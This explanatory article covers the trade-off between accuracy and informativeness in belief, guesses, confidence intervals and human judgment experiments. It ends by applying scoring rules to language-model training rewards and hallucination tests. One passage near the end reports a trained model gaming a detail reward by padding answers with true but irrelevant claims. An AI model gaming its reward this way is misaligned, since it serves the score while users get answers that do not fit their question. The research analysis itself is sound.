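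Horowitz notes that, on such an account, people use different decision rules at different stages of their lives, whereas practical values guide choices throughout. Schwarz raises a more serious problem in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*. He thinks a rational person should be confident from the start that observed patterns will continue and that witnesses tell the truth. But the rule in the simple case treats a claim and its negation alike, so if it allows a starting credence of 0.7 that patterns will continue, it also allows a starting credence of 0.7 that they won't.

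In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic gives the inaccuracy score a role in choosing initial credences. He defines the risk-free credence as the one whose inaccuracy is the same whether the claim is true or false. This credence is 0.5 under the Brier score, but it may differ under a score that penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. In one of his examples it is 0.42. Two people who want to minimize risk but worry about different errors will therefore start from different credences. The distinction between false positives and false negatives has a clearer role here than James's contrast between seeking truth and avoiding error.

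### When is a credence high enough for belief?

Horowitz allows that James's aims may still affect full belief, even if they don't affect credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a simple account of how they could, due to Kenny Easwaran and to Kevin Dorst, the co-author of *Good Guesses*. It generalizes Hempel's measure. Believing a truth is worth R, believing a falsehood is worth −W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. The expected value of believing a claim A is

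P(A) × R − (1 − P(A)) × W.

This is above zero if P(A) × (R + W) is greater than W, so a person should believe A if

P(A) > W/(R + W).

Hempel made the gain and the loss equal, which put his threshold at one half. If a false belief is instead twice as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 2/3, and the friend should believe "Yale or Harvard", in which her credence is 0.68. If a false belief is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75 and she should suspend judgment. Kelly's claim about James therefore holds for belief. One person may rationally believe something that another person with the same evidence and credences does not.

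If R and W are fixed, the threshold for belief doesn't depend on a claim's content, so it is the same for "Yale" as for "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". Daniel Rothschild considers values that vary with the claim. A true belief about the fundamental laws of physics might be worth 10 and a false one −20, while the values for the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park might be 1 and −2. Both thresholds are still 2/3, because only the ratio of W to R matters. To make informative claims easier to believe, we have to let that ratio vary with the claim too.

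For example, we could set R equal to a claim's content and W at 0.4 for every claim. The threshold for "Yale" is then 0.4/(0.75 + 0.4) = 0.35, so the friend should believe it, since her credence in it is 0.38. But "not Yale" has a content of 0.25, so its threshold is 0.4/(0.25 + 0.4) = 0.615, and her credence in it is 0.62. If she judges each claim separately, she should believe both.

The contradiction arises because a true belief in "Yale" adds more to the score than a false belief subtracts. If R and W were the same for all claims, and W were greater than R, two beliefs that could not both be true would score at most R − W, which is less than the score for suspending judgment on both. But this prevents only conflicts between two claims. The lottery paradox returns in any fair lottery with more than 1 + W/R tickets, so a person who wants consistent beliefs still has to compare whole answers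 to a question, as Levi's rule requires.

### Ranges for numbers

People often answer questions about quantities with a range, such as "between 5 and 15". Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discuss a score for such answers, the interval score, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). The questioner first sets a confidence level, such as 90%. The forecaster then gives a range that should contain the true value with that probability. Her penalty is the width of the range plus, if the true value lies outside it, a multiple of the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range. The multiple is 2 divided by the permitted chance of a miss, so it is 2/0.1 = 20 at 90% and 2/0.5 = 4 at 50%.

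Suppose again that Latif applied to 8 law schools:

| Range | Width | Missed by | Penalty at 90% | Penalty at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 to 20 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 5 |
| 19 to 20 | 1 | 11 | 221 | 45 |

The near miss "9 to 10" does worse than the empty answer "1 to 20" at 90%, but better than the true answer "5 to 15" at 50%. Niiniluoto's measure of truthlikeness also ranked "9 to 10" above "5 to 15".

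The size of the penalty gives the forecaster a reason to report an honest range. If she lowers the bottom of her range by one unit, she adds 1 to its width. At 90% confidence, she also reduces her penalty by 20 whenever the true value lies below the range. For a quantity that varies continuously, the added width and the expected reduction in penalty balance when the chance of a value below the range is 1 in 20. The same is true at the top, so the best range leaves out 5% at each end. The forecaster doesn't need to decide how to weigh width against misses, because the person who asked for the range did so by choosing the confidence level. That choice plays the same role as Levi's q, since at a lower confidence level the best range is narrower and misses are more frequent.

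Gneiting, Raftery and Fadoua Balabdaoui describe the general aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Her forecasts are sharp if they concentrate probability on few possibilities. Calibration comes first under this aim, so a gain in sharpness can't make up for a loss of calibration.

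Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose many students each choose one of the same four schools, and a forecaster gives each school 25% for every student. Exactly a quarter of the outcomes to which she gives 25% will happen, so she is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but her forecasts are useless. A second forecaster, who knows how popular the schools are, can be calibrated and somewhat sharper. A third, who has seen where each student paid a deposit and is right 97% of the time, can be much sharper, giving 97% to that school and 1% to each of the others. The three forecasters' average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.75, 0.71 and about 0.06. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper ones get better Brier scores, as the slogan requires.

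### Accuracy built from guesses

Some philosophers distrust treating accuracy as a quantity in which gains on one claim can make up for losses on another. Horowitz (2026), in the book manuscript *Guesswork*, tries to avoid treating it this way. On her account, a person's credences are accurate to the extent that they license true guesses. A guess is a forced choice between two claims, made only to pick a true one. The person may choose whichever claim she thinks more probable, and the choice counts for or against her accuracy only if exactly one of the claims is true.

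If Latif goes to Stanford, the friend's credences do badly on Stanford versus Yale and Stanford versus Harvard, but well on Stanford versus NYU. Someone with flat credences may guess either way on all three. Horowitz ranks someone who may guess either way below someone who must guess the true option and above someone who must guess the false one.

These choices depend only on the order of a person's credences, so they do not distinguish a credence of 0.8 in rain from one of 0.6. To distinguish them, Horowitz considers many more choices. In a version by Gabrielle Kerbel, two people choose between a true claim and the claim that a biased coin, with a 0.7 chance of heads, will land heads. The person with a credence of 0.8 in the true claim chooses it, while the person with a credence of 0.6 chooses heads and is wrong if the coin lands tails. Coins with a range of biases would separate any two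 credences in this way.

The coins play the same role as the cutoffs in Schervish's theorem, since a person chooses the claim over the coin only if her credence is above the coin's chance of heads. Levinstein's method assigns a weight to each cutoff and adds up the losses. Horowitz avoids the weights but can make fewer comparisons as a result. She justifies only a limited version of the principle that credences are more accurate when they are closer to the truth. To show that a rational person will regard her own credences as the most accurate, Horowitz has to assume that the person has credences about a rich enough range of claims.

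Horowitz sets informativeness aside. She mentions Dorst and Mandelkern's example of Latif but says their complications do not arise for her, because her guessers have only two options and no reason to do anything but guess truly. They never have to choose between "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard".

### From credences back to words

People who ask where Latif will go usually expect a few words in reply, not four probabilities. Even a friend with perfectly accurate credences has to choose her words, and she can't use a score for credences to choose them unless we also specify which credences the words convey.

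One simple convention is to treat an answer as dividing all its probability equally among the schools it names. The friend can then calculate the expected Brier score of each of her natural answers:

| Answer | Credences it conveys | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 for Yale | 1.24 |
| Yale or Harvard | 1/2 each | 0.82 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 1/3 each | 0.747 |
| Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU | 1/4 each | 0.75 |

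"Yale, Harvard or Stanford" scores best, but only slightly better than saying nothing. The convention is also unfair to the friend who says "Yale", because few listeners would conclude that she was certain. If they took her to mean only that Yale was the most likely school, her answer would convey something true about her credences and should score much better. A different convention could therefore reverse the ranking of the answers without any change in what the friend believes about Latif.

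## Do people trade accuracy for informativeness?

Psychologists have tested whether people will give up some accuracy to get a more informative answer. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates of a quantity by preference. "Graininess" here means how coarse or fine an estimate is.

In one question from Yaniv and Foster's (1997) *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". After learning that the correct number was 159, 90% of them said "140 to 150" was the better estimate, although only "50 to 300" contained the correct number.

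Levi's rule and the J rule can't produce this preference, because neither ever scores an error above a truth. Measures of truthlikeness can produce it, and so can the interval score, which at 90% confidence gives the narrow range a penalty of 190 and the wide one a penalty of 250.

The participants may have been judging the speaker as well as the answer. Someone who says "140 to 150" evidently has some idea of the size of the United Nations, while "50 to 300" could come from someone with almost none. In an earlier study, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked about the speaker directly. They told people to imagine that they were senators comparing two aides' estimates with the truth, and asked which aide they would rather consult in future. For example, one aide put federal spending on education at $20 to 40 billion and the other at $18 to 20 billion, when the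 true figure was $22.5 billion. It can be sensible to go back to an aide whose answer was false if she seems to know more, but that doesn't make her false answer better than a true one.

### A formula for the trade

Yaniv and Foster assume that people dislike both error and width in an estimate, and that the two dislikes add up. If t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width, then

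total penalty = |t − m|/g + a penalty that rises with g.

Dividing by g measures the error against the precision the speaker claimed. "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" have midpoints about equally far from 159, but their relative errors are 1.45 and 14. Widening a range reduces its relative error but increases its width penalty.

Suppose the width penalty is k times the natural logarithm of g. "140 to 150" then has a total penalty of 1.4 + 2.30k, and "50 to 300" has 0.06 + 5.52k. The narrow range has the lower total if k is above about 0.42. The rankings in the 1995 studies supported an additive model of this general kind.

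The formula is less convincing as advice. Suppose a speaker knows that a number is either 140 or 150. With k above 1.24, "144 to 146" has a lower penalty than "140 to 150", even though she knows the number is outside the narrower range. If she followed the formula, she would have to say something she doesn't believe, like the forecaster who minimized expected distance from the truth.

People may also judge wide ranges more favorably than the United Nations example implies. *The boundary effect* (2018) suggests that a wide forecast, though less informative when issued, may look better in retrospect because it covers more outcomes. A range of 50 to 300 countries is so wide that people may give it little credit for being right.

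People make a similar trade when they choose how precise to make their own answers. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust the precision of their answers to balance accuracy and informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied cases where no answer is both informative enough and safe enough. People were free to be as vague as they liked, but they often gave answers in which they had too little confidence by their own standards, especially when they knew little. They could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that was allowed, so an experiment that excludes this reply may exaggerate how willing people are to risk error.

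### Linda the bank teller

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a study of the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

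Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people who make this judgment are rating the two statements as guesses. Suppose the question is whether Linda is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, which gives four cells. Suppose also that someone has a credence of 0.10 that she is a bank teller and 0.09 that she is a feminist bank teller. "Bank teller" leaves two cells open and scores 0.10 × J^0.5. "Feminist bank teller" leaves one open and scores 0.09 × J^0.75, which is higher if J is above 1.52.

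Levi gave an earlier explanation of the same kind. On his rule, "bank teller" scores 0.10 − 0.5q and "feminist bank teller" scores 0.09 − 0.25q, where q is the weight given to information. "Feminist bank teller" therefore scores higher whenever q is above 0.04, so even a slight interest in information reverses the order. But once q is above 0.36, a contradiction scores higher than either statement, which is a problem for a theory of how people rank poor answers.

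Neither calculation makes the conjunction more probable. Dorst and Mandelkern claim that people often make no mistake, because in many versions of the task it is reasonable to rate the statements as guesses. They accept that people are mistaken when the instructions clearly ask for probabilities, but they find the mistake understandable.

An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter challenges the more generous reading. As Yaniv and Foster describe it, participants read a description of a person and predicted the person's category. They often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that included it, such as the natural sciences. They did so even in a version where the broader category had the higher expected payoff. This supports the view that people are drawn to informative answers, but someone who gives up expected winnings in a game that rewards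 being right is making a mistake.

The explanation also depends on which question people have in mind. Suppose the added detail is that Linda owns an umbrella, and someone's credence that she is a bank teller with an umbrella is 0.095. If the question has cells for umbrella owners and non-owners, both rules rank this statement above "feminist bank teller". Yet it has none of that statement's appeal, because nothing in Linda's description suggests an umbrella. Dorst and Mandelkern could plausibly reply that nobody takes the question to be about umbrellas, but then their theory needs a further assumption about why feminism is part of the question in order to predict the fallacy. A simpler hypothesis is that people respond to how well a statement fits the description.

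### Guesses as compressed descriptions

In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) start from what a listener can learn from a guess. If there are four possible schools and a friend guesses "Yale or Harvard", she implies that these two are more likely than the other two, but gives no reason to think either is more likely than the other. Her guess is a compressed description of her four credences.

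In their model, the listener takes each outcome the speaker names to be γ times as likely as each one she leaves out, where γ is a number above 1. If γ is 4, "Yale or Harvard" conveys credences of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The best guess is the one whose conveyed credences, Q, are closest to the speaker's own, P. The model measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

the sum, over all cells C, of P(C) × log(P(C)/Q(C)).

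For Latif, with γ at 4 and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.114 for "Yale", 0.055 for "Yale or Harvard", 0.040 for "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" and 0.081 for all four. Naming all four schools gives a higher divergence than naming two or three because it suggests that they are equally likely.

The model still contains a trade-off. If a question has n cells and the guess A names c of them, the divergence equals

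ln(n + (γ − 1)c) − P(A) × ln γ

plus a term that is the same for every guess. So a guess improves as it becomes more probable and gets worse as it names more outcomes. Quillien and colleagues regard the two approaches as compatible, and suggest that people may favour probable and specific guesses because such guesses usually convey their credences well.

The approaches can disagree when two outcomes are equally likely. Imagine a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue, from which someone will draw a ball at random. The table compares the compression model with the J rule and with Skipper's version of it, which measures content by a logarithm. A good guess has a low divergence but a high score on the other two rules:

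| Guess | Probability | Divergence, γ = 4 | J rule, J = 5 | Skipper's rule, J = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.42 | 0.103 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Red or green | 0.67 | 0.113 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| Red, green or yellow | 0.92 | 0.029 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Any of the four | 1 | 0.121 | 1 | 1 |

The guess "red or green" wrongly suggests that green is more likely than yellow, so on the compression model it is worse than both the shorter and the longer guess. Quillien and colleagues prove that the J rule can never produce this pattern. Skipper's rule can, as the last column shows, so finding the pattern would count against the J rule's way of measuring content, but not against trade-offs in general.

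### What people did with the boxes

Quillien and colleagues tested the models on boxes of 12 balls in four colours. In two rating studies, 38 and 39 American participants saw either 13 or 10 boxes and rated four guesses about each on a scale from 1 to 9. The guesses named the most common colour, the two most common, and so on.

The average ratings mostly followed the probability of the guess. When the researchers fitted the J rule to the whole group, the best fit was J = 1, at which information has no value. One exception was a box with nine balls of one colour and one of each of the others, for which people on average preferred guessing the single common colour (probability 0.75) to guessing three colours (probability 0.92).

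The averages hid differences between participants. A model based on probability alone best fit about half of them, and the compression model best fit about two thirds of the rest. In *The logic of guesses*, an earlier analysis of the same ratings, Quillien and Lucas (2022) found that most people gave their highest marks to guesses that named all four colours. These results raise a difficulty for the explanation of the conjunction fallacy, because if so many people rate guesses by probability when explicitly asked how good the guesses are, it is less clear why people would consider informativeness when asked about Linda's probability. One difference from the Linda problem is that the balls were in plain view, so the probabilities were easy to see.

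People behaved differently when they made up their own guesses. In Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Quillien describes a study in which participants clicked on as many of the four colours as they liked:

| Balls of each colour | What people named |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Almost everyone named all four colours |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | About half named one colour and half named two |
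| 9, 1, 1, 1 | Most named one colour |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | Most named either one colour or three |

Both the J rule and the compression model fit these choices fairly well overall. The compression model fits better for the last box, where the J rule wrongly predicted that most people would name two colours.

The first two boxes are also a problem for the J rule if each person has a fixed J. Naming one colour for the 6, 3, 2, 1 box is best only if J is above 5.06, but naming all four for the even box is best only if J is below 3.16. Dorst and Mandelkern could reply that J varies between questions. But when Quillien and colleagues let J take the value that made one guess stand out most, the model fitted the ratings no better.

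These experiments show how people guess, but not that they guess well. Quillien and colleagues think the right standard depends on the task. Someone betting on a horse should care about the probability of winning, all else being equal, while someone telling a friend about a race may do better to convey the whole picture.

### Are narrow ranges a sign of overconfidence?

If someone gives many 95% confidence intervals, about 95% should contain the true value, but in practice far fewer do. Psychologists call this overprecision. In a dissertation on the subject, Haran describes it as the most robust type of overconfidence and the hardest to correct. Ranges that should be right 90% of the time are typically right about half the time. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, the average hit rates were between 30% and 35%.

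Yaniv and Foster suggested in 1997 that people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. They put the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups, mostly about quantities and dates, but asked for the ranges in different ways:

| Request | People | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a range you would give a friend in conversation | 44 | 55% |
| Give a 95% confidence interval | 43 | 43% |
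| Give a best guess and the error you expect, plus or minus | 44 | 45% |

People who had to be 95% confident did not give significantly wider ranges than the others. To be right 95% of the time, the median person in that group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States, for example, would have had to run from below zero to 740 million.

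The ranges were still useful, because people tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger, and the typical error was about the size of the range. Yaniv and Foster therefore advise listeners to treat a range as a sign of how far off the speaker might be, rather than as limits that almost certainly contain the truth.

Other findings suggest that people know their ranges are likely to miss the truth. In one experiment, people who had given ten 90% intervals estimated on average that only six were right. In another, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a range directly, but 57% when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. A trade-off would explain the difference, because a lower limit of 60 is no more precise than a lower limit of 50, so people gain no precision by moving it closer to their best guess. But 57% is well short of 80%, so the desire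 for a narrow range can't fully explain why the intervals miss so often.

A rival account does not assume any such desire. *The samplr package* follows work by Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson in assuming that people draw a fixed number of samples from what they know and base their range on those. Suppose someone thinks of three plausible values and reports the lowest and the highest. If the true value behaves like a fourth draw from the same source, it is equally likely to have any of the four ranks, so it falls within the reported range only half the time. She would need 19 samples to reach 90%. On this account, people sincerely try to give the range requested but underestimate how likely the true value is to fall outside the one they give.

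A trade-off also can't explain errors that people don't know they are making. In *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments*, 31 people judged the weights of boxes by giving ranges as wide as they chose. Only 20.8% of the ranges contained the true weight. The boxes produced a well-known illusion in which a larger object feels lighter than a smaller one of the same weight. This illusion can make a person miss the true weight even when she thinks her range is more than wide enough.

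Even if people do trade accuracy for informativeness, a person who is asked for 95% intervals and gives ones that are right 43% of the time has not done what was asked. Giving narrow intervals may serve her well in conversation, where "between 5 and 8" is a poor answer to someone asking when she will arrive for dinner, but it is a problem if someone relies on the stated confidence level to decide how much medicine to stock. Yaniv and Foster cite research in which business managers gave 90% intervals about their own industries, and only 38% to 58% of the intervals contained the truth.

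Paying people for accuracy could help to separate the explanations, provided the payment rewards honest ranges. Rewarding every range that contains the truth encourages absurdly wide ones. Rewarding people for being right exactly 95% of the time has a similar defect because, as students pointed out to Yaniv and Foster, they could give an enormous range for 95% of the questions. The interval score avoids both problems, since an honest range has the lowest expected penalty. If people understood that payment and still gave narrow ranges, a deliberate preference for informative answers would be a less likely cause.

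### What ratings of answers measure

The experiments give conflicting results about how much people value information, partly because participants were asked to do different things. Most people preferred a false but narrow range in answer to a question about the United Nations, while many people who rated guesses about coloured balls preferred an answer that could not be wrong. People who made their own guesses usually avoided that answer unless the colours were evenly balanced. Anyone who uses human ratings to measure the quality of answers therefore has to specify whether raters should judge an answer's truth, its usefulness or the competence of the person who gave it, because raters who are only asked "how good is this?" must each decide for themselves.

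The timing of the ratings also matters. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can see immediately how informative an estimate is, but often has to wait to learn whether it was accurate. Raters who can't check an answer will tend to reward precision, even when the speaker has no grounds for it. Giving them the correct answer helps, but they may then penalize a reasonable guess for being unlucky. If Latif goes to Stanford, the guess "Yale" looks worse than it did when the friend had only the percentages.

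Averaging ratings can also conceal disagreement about what makes an answer good. If half the raters care only about probability and half prefer specific answers, the mean depends on that split, and a different split could reverse the ranking. Asking separately whether an answer is true and how far it narrows the question would reveal the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

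## How could these rules score a language model's answers?

Developers of language models also have to decide how to weigh truth against information. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes replies to users' messages. Developers often improve one by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, another program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more common. If the reward depended only on truth, training would favour vague answers like "somewhere". The rules for acceptance and guessing suggest ways to reward information as well.

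To apply any of these rules, a developer has to find out whether an answer is true. Suppose that she can look this up. She still has to settle four things before she can calculate a reward:

- the cells of the question, such as single years
- the measure of content, such as cont (the share of cells ruled out) or bits
- the weight on content, such as Levi's q or Dorst and Mandelkern's J
- the score for a false answer, which could be zero, a penalty or partial credit

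She does not have to know the model's credences. If the model answers many similar questions with a year and is right half the time, its average reward will equal the expected value for a credence of 0.5.

### A date in a known century

Suppose that someone asks a model in which year a certain bridge opened, and that everyone knows it was in the nineteenth century. The question has 100 cells, one for each year. On questions like this one, the model's best year is right 50% of the time and its best decade 80% of the time:

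| Answer | P | M | cont | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.64 |
| The 1880s | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.32 |
| The nineteenth century | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the year instead of just the decade raises cont by only 0.09, because the decade already rules out 90 of the 100 years, but it doubles the content measured in bits.

On Levi's rule, the three answers score 0.5 − 0.01q, 0.8 − 0.1q and 1 − q. The decade scores higher than the century once q is above 0.22, but the year would need a q above 3.33, and Levi's limit is 1. On the J rule, the year scores 0.5 × J^0.99 and the decade 0.8 × J^0.9, so the year is better only if J is above about 185. If we simply multiply probability by bits, the year wins at once, by 3.32 to 2.66. The next table adds Hempel's measure and Skipper's version of the J rule:

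| Rule | Decade beats century | Year beats decade |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Always | Never |
| Levi | q above 0.22 | Never |
| J rule | J above 1.28 | J above 185 |
| Skipper | J above 1.10 | J above 1.23 |
| Probability × bits | Always | Always |

Skipper's rule differs from the J rule only in measuring content by a logarithm, yet this reduces the J needed to favour the year from 185 to 1.23. Levi's rule is just as sensitive to how content is measured. If we measured content in bits and rescaled it so that a single year had a content of 1, his weighted sum would favour the year at any q above 0.6. A developer who tunes the weight carefully but chooses the measure of content arbitrarily therefore leaves part of the decision to chance.

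Neither measure suits every user. Under Levi's rule at its boldest, the model names the year only if the other nine years of the decade have a total credence below 0.09. That may suit someone who wants to know whether the bridge is older than the railway. Scoring by probability times bits ranks the year above the decade whenever the year has more than half of the decade's credence, so the model would name a year that was right only 41% of the time. Someone who wants to look up newspaper reports of the opening might accept those odds.

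Another test is the case where the model has no idea of the date and gives every year in the century a credence of 0.01. Levi's rule then recommends the whole century for any q below 1. Maximizing probability times bits selects an arbitrary set of 37 years, which will be wrong 63% of the time. The J rule has the same defect when J is high. At J = 185, it recommends an arbitrary set of 19 years.

A penalty for false answers can prevent this. If the penalty is 1.44 bits or more, a model with no information about the date does best by giving only the century. If it is more than 2.2 bits, the model in the original example does better with the decade than with the year. Partial credit for near misses has the opposite effect. Suppose the bridge opened in 1884 and the developer gives "1885" the same credit as the correct decade. The model can then never score higher by answering "the 1880s" than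 by naming a year in that decade.

The choice of cells can also change the result. Suppose the developer lists all 1,000 years of the millennium, although nobody doubts the century. Levi's rule then ranks the century above the decade at every permitted q, because ruling out 90 years is now worth only 0.09. Under probability times bits, the top answer switches from the year to the decade, which now scores 5.32 to the year's 4.98. Only Skipper's rule is unaffected, because he designed it to ignore irrelevant cells.

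### Penalties for wrong answers in tests

Most tests of language models score answers much more crudely than any of these rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong. "I don't know" earns nothing on those nine, so guessing can only help a model's score. They think this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

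A vague answer often scores no better than "I don't know". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites earlier work showing that standard question-answering tests accept only one level of detail. If the reference answer is "1884", a grader will mark "the 1880s" wrong, although it is true.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is

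p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t at 0.9 it is 9. (At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper gives 2.) Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties of this kind.

This is the rule for belief that generalizes Hempel's measure, with the value of a truth set at 1. It is also Levi's rule for an inquirer who can only give a complete answer or suspend judgment. Under Levi's rule, naming the year in the date example beats suspending judgment if P − 0.01q > 1 − q, which simplifies to P > 1 − 0.99q. A threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a q of about 0.25.

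With only two options, the model has to withhold much of what it could tell us. At a threshold of 0.75, "1884" has an expected score of −1, so the model should say "I don't know", even though it could name the decade and be right 80% of the time. If the developer simply accepted vague answers as correct, "the 1880s" would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but "the nineteenth century" would score 1, so the model should give the century. The developer also has to make the reward for a true answer depend on its content. If a true answer scores its cont and a false one still loses 3 points, the decade has the highest expected score, at 0.12, compared with 0 for the century and about −1 for the year.

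Kalai and colleagues recognize that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" do not cover every case, and they mention omitting details as another way to signal uncertainty. They also describe a goal that covers vague answers, in which a model gives the most useful response that it has at least confidence t in. If t is 0.75, that response would be the decade.

They want the threshold included in the question because different penalties call for different behaviour. If the penalty is left out, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better under some penalties, and the ranking will partly reflect which model's level of caution happens to suit the one used. If the penalty is included, a single model can adapt and do well at every threshold. In a 2026 article, Kalai and his co-authors call such tests "open rubric" evaluations and suggest making open-rubric versions of existing tests, since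 specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) builds on the proposal by comparing models trained to abstain with methods that filter a model's answers after it produces them.

### Rewarding the number of true claims

A test about dates is fairly simple because each answer makes one claim. A biography may make dozens, and a model can avoid errors by leaving most of them out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding accuracy alone could lead to short answers with little detail. They used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate factual claims and searches the web for evidence of each. If an answer makes T claims and F of them have support, their reward is

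F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R.

The first term is close to the answer's precision, the share of its claims that have support. The second rewards detail. In the third, R is 1 if another model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. λ and μ are weights. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which compares its own method with this one, also describes detail and relevance as safeguards against very short answers.

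The formula implies a confidence threshold for each additional claim. Suppose an answer makes 40 claims and 30 are supported, so the first term is 30/41, or 0.73. If we ignore relevance and set λ to 0, another claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 0.73. The threshold falls to 0.72 when λ is 0.01 and to 0.65 when λ is 0.1. The detail weight λ therefore works like Levi's q, since raising it justifies bolder claims.

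But the detail term counts claims without measuring how specific they are. "The bridge opened in the nineteenth century" counts as one supported claim, just as "The bridge opened in 1884" does. For an answer with a single claim, the first two terms are both proportional to the claim's probability, so they give the century a higher score than the year or the decade, however large λ is. Only the relevance term could give the year or the decade an advantage.

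Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, preferred the new answers to those of the original model:

| Reward | λ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
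| Precision only | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision increased both, but the answers got worse. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is the problem of "Yale, and it is cold in London", and it arises because the reward measures content without regard to the question.

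With relevance in the reward, a larger λ did produce more detail. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones per answer. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, so precision hardly changed, but the win rate fell by nearly nine percentage points. Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ at 0, which had no separate reward term for detail, as their main model. It still made 23% more supported claims than the original.

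The 1 added to T may be part of the reason. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that it slightly favours longer answers with the same precision. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.91, while one with 50 out of 50 scores 0.98.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains with a tenth of the training steps. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They accept that such a short run can't show whether the full method works. They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term included. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies by the model trained on this reward, which was at the low end of the range for the methods that produced long answers. The experiment therefore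 doesn't show that the reward made this padding more common.

### Fixing the question first

A developer can discourage padding by deciding in advance what a good answer should cover. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models each write a checklist of required and optional points for every question, and a third model merge the lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and optional points count only if it covers all the required ones. The checklist breaks a broad request, such as one for a biography, into smaller questions that the answer should settle.

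They compared this score with rewards based on support, which was all or nothing: 1 if every sentence had support and 0 if any did not. These are their results for an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
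| Support, detail and relevance | 50% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| Support and checklist | 50% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |

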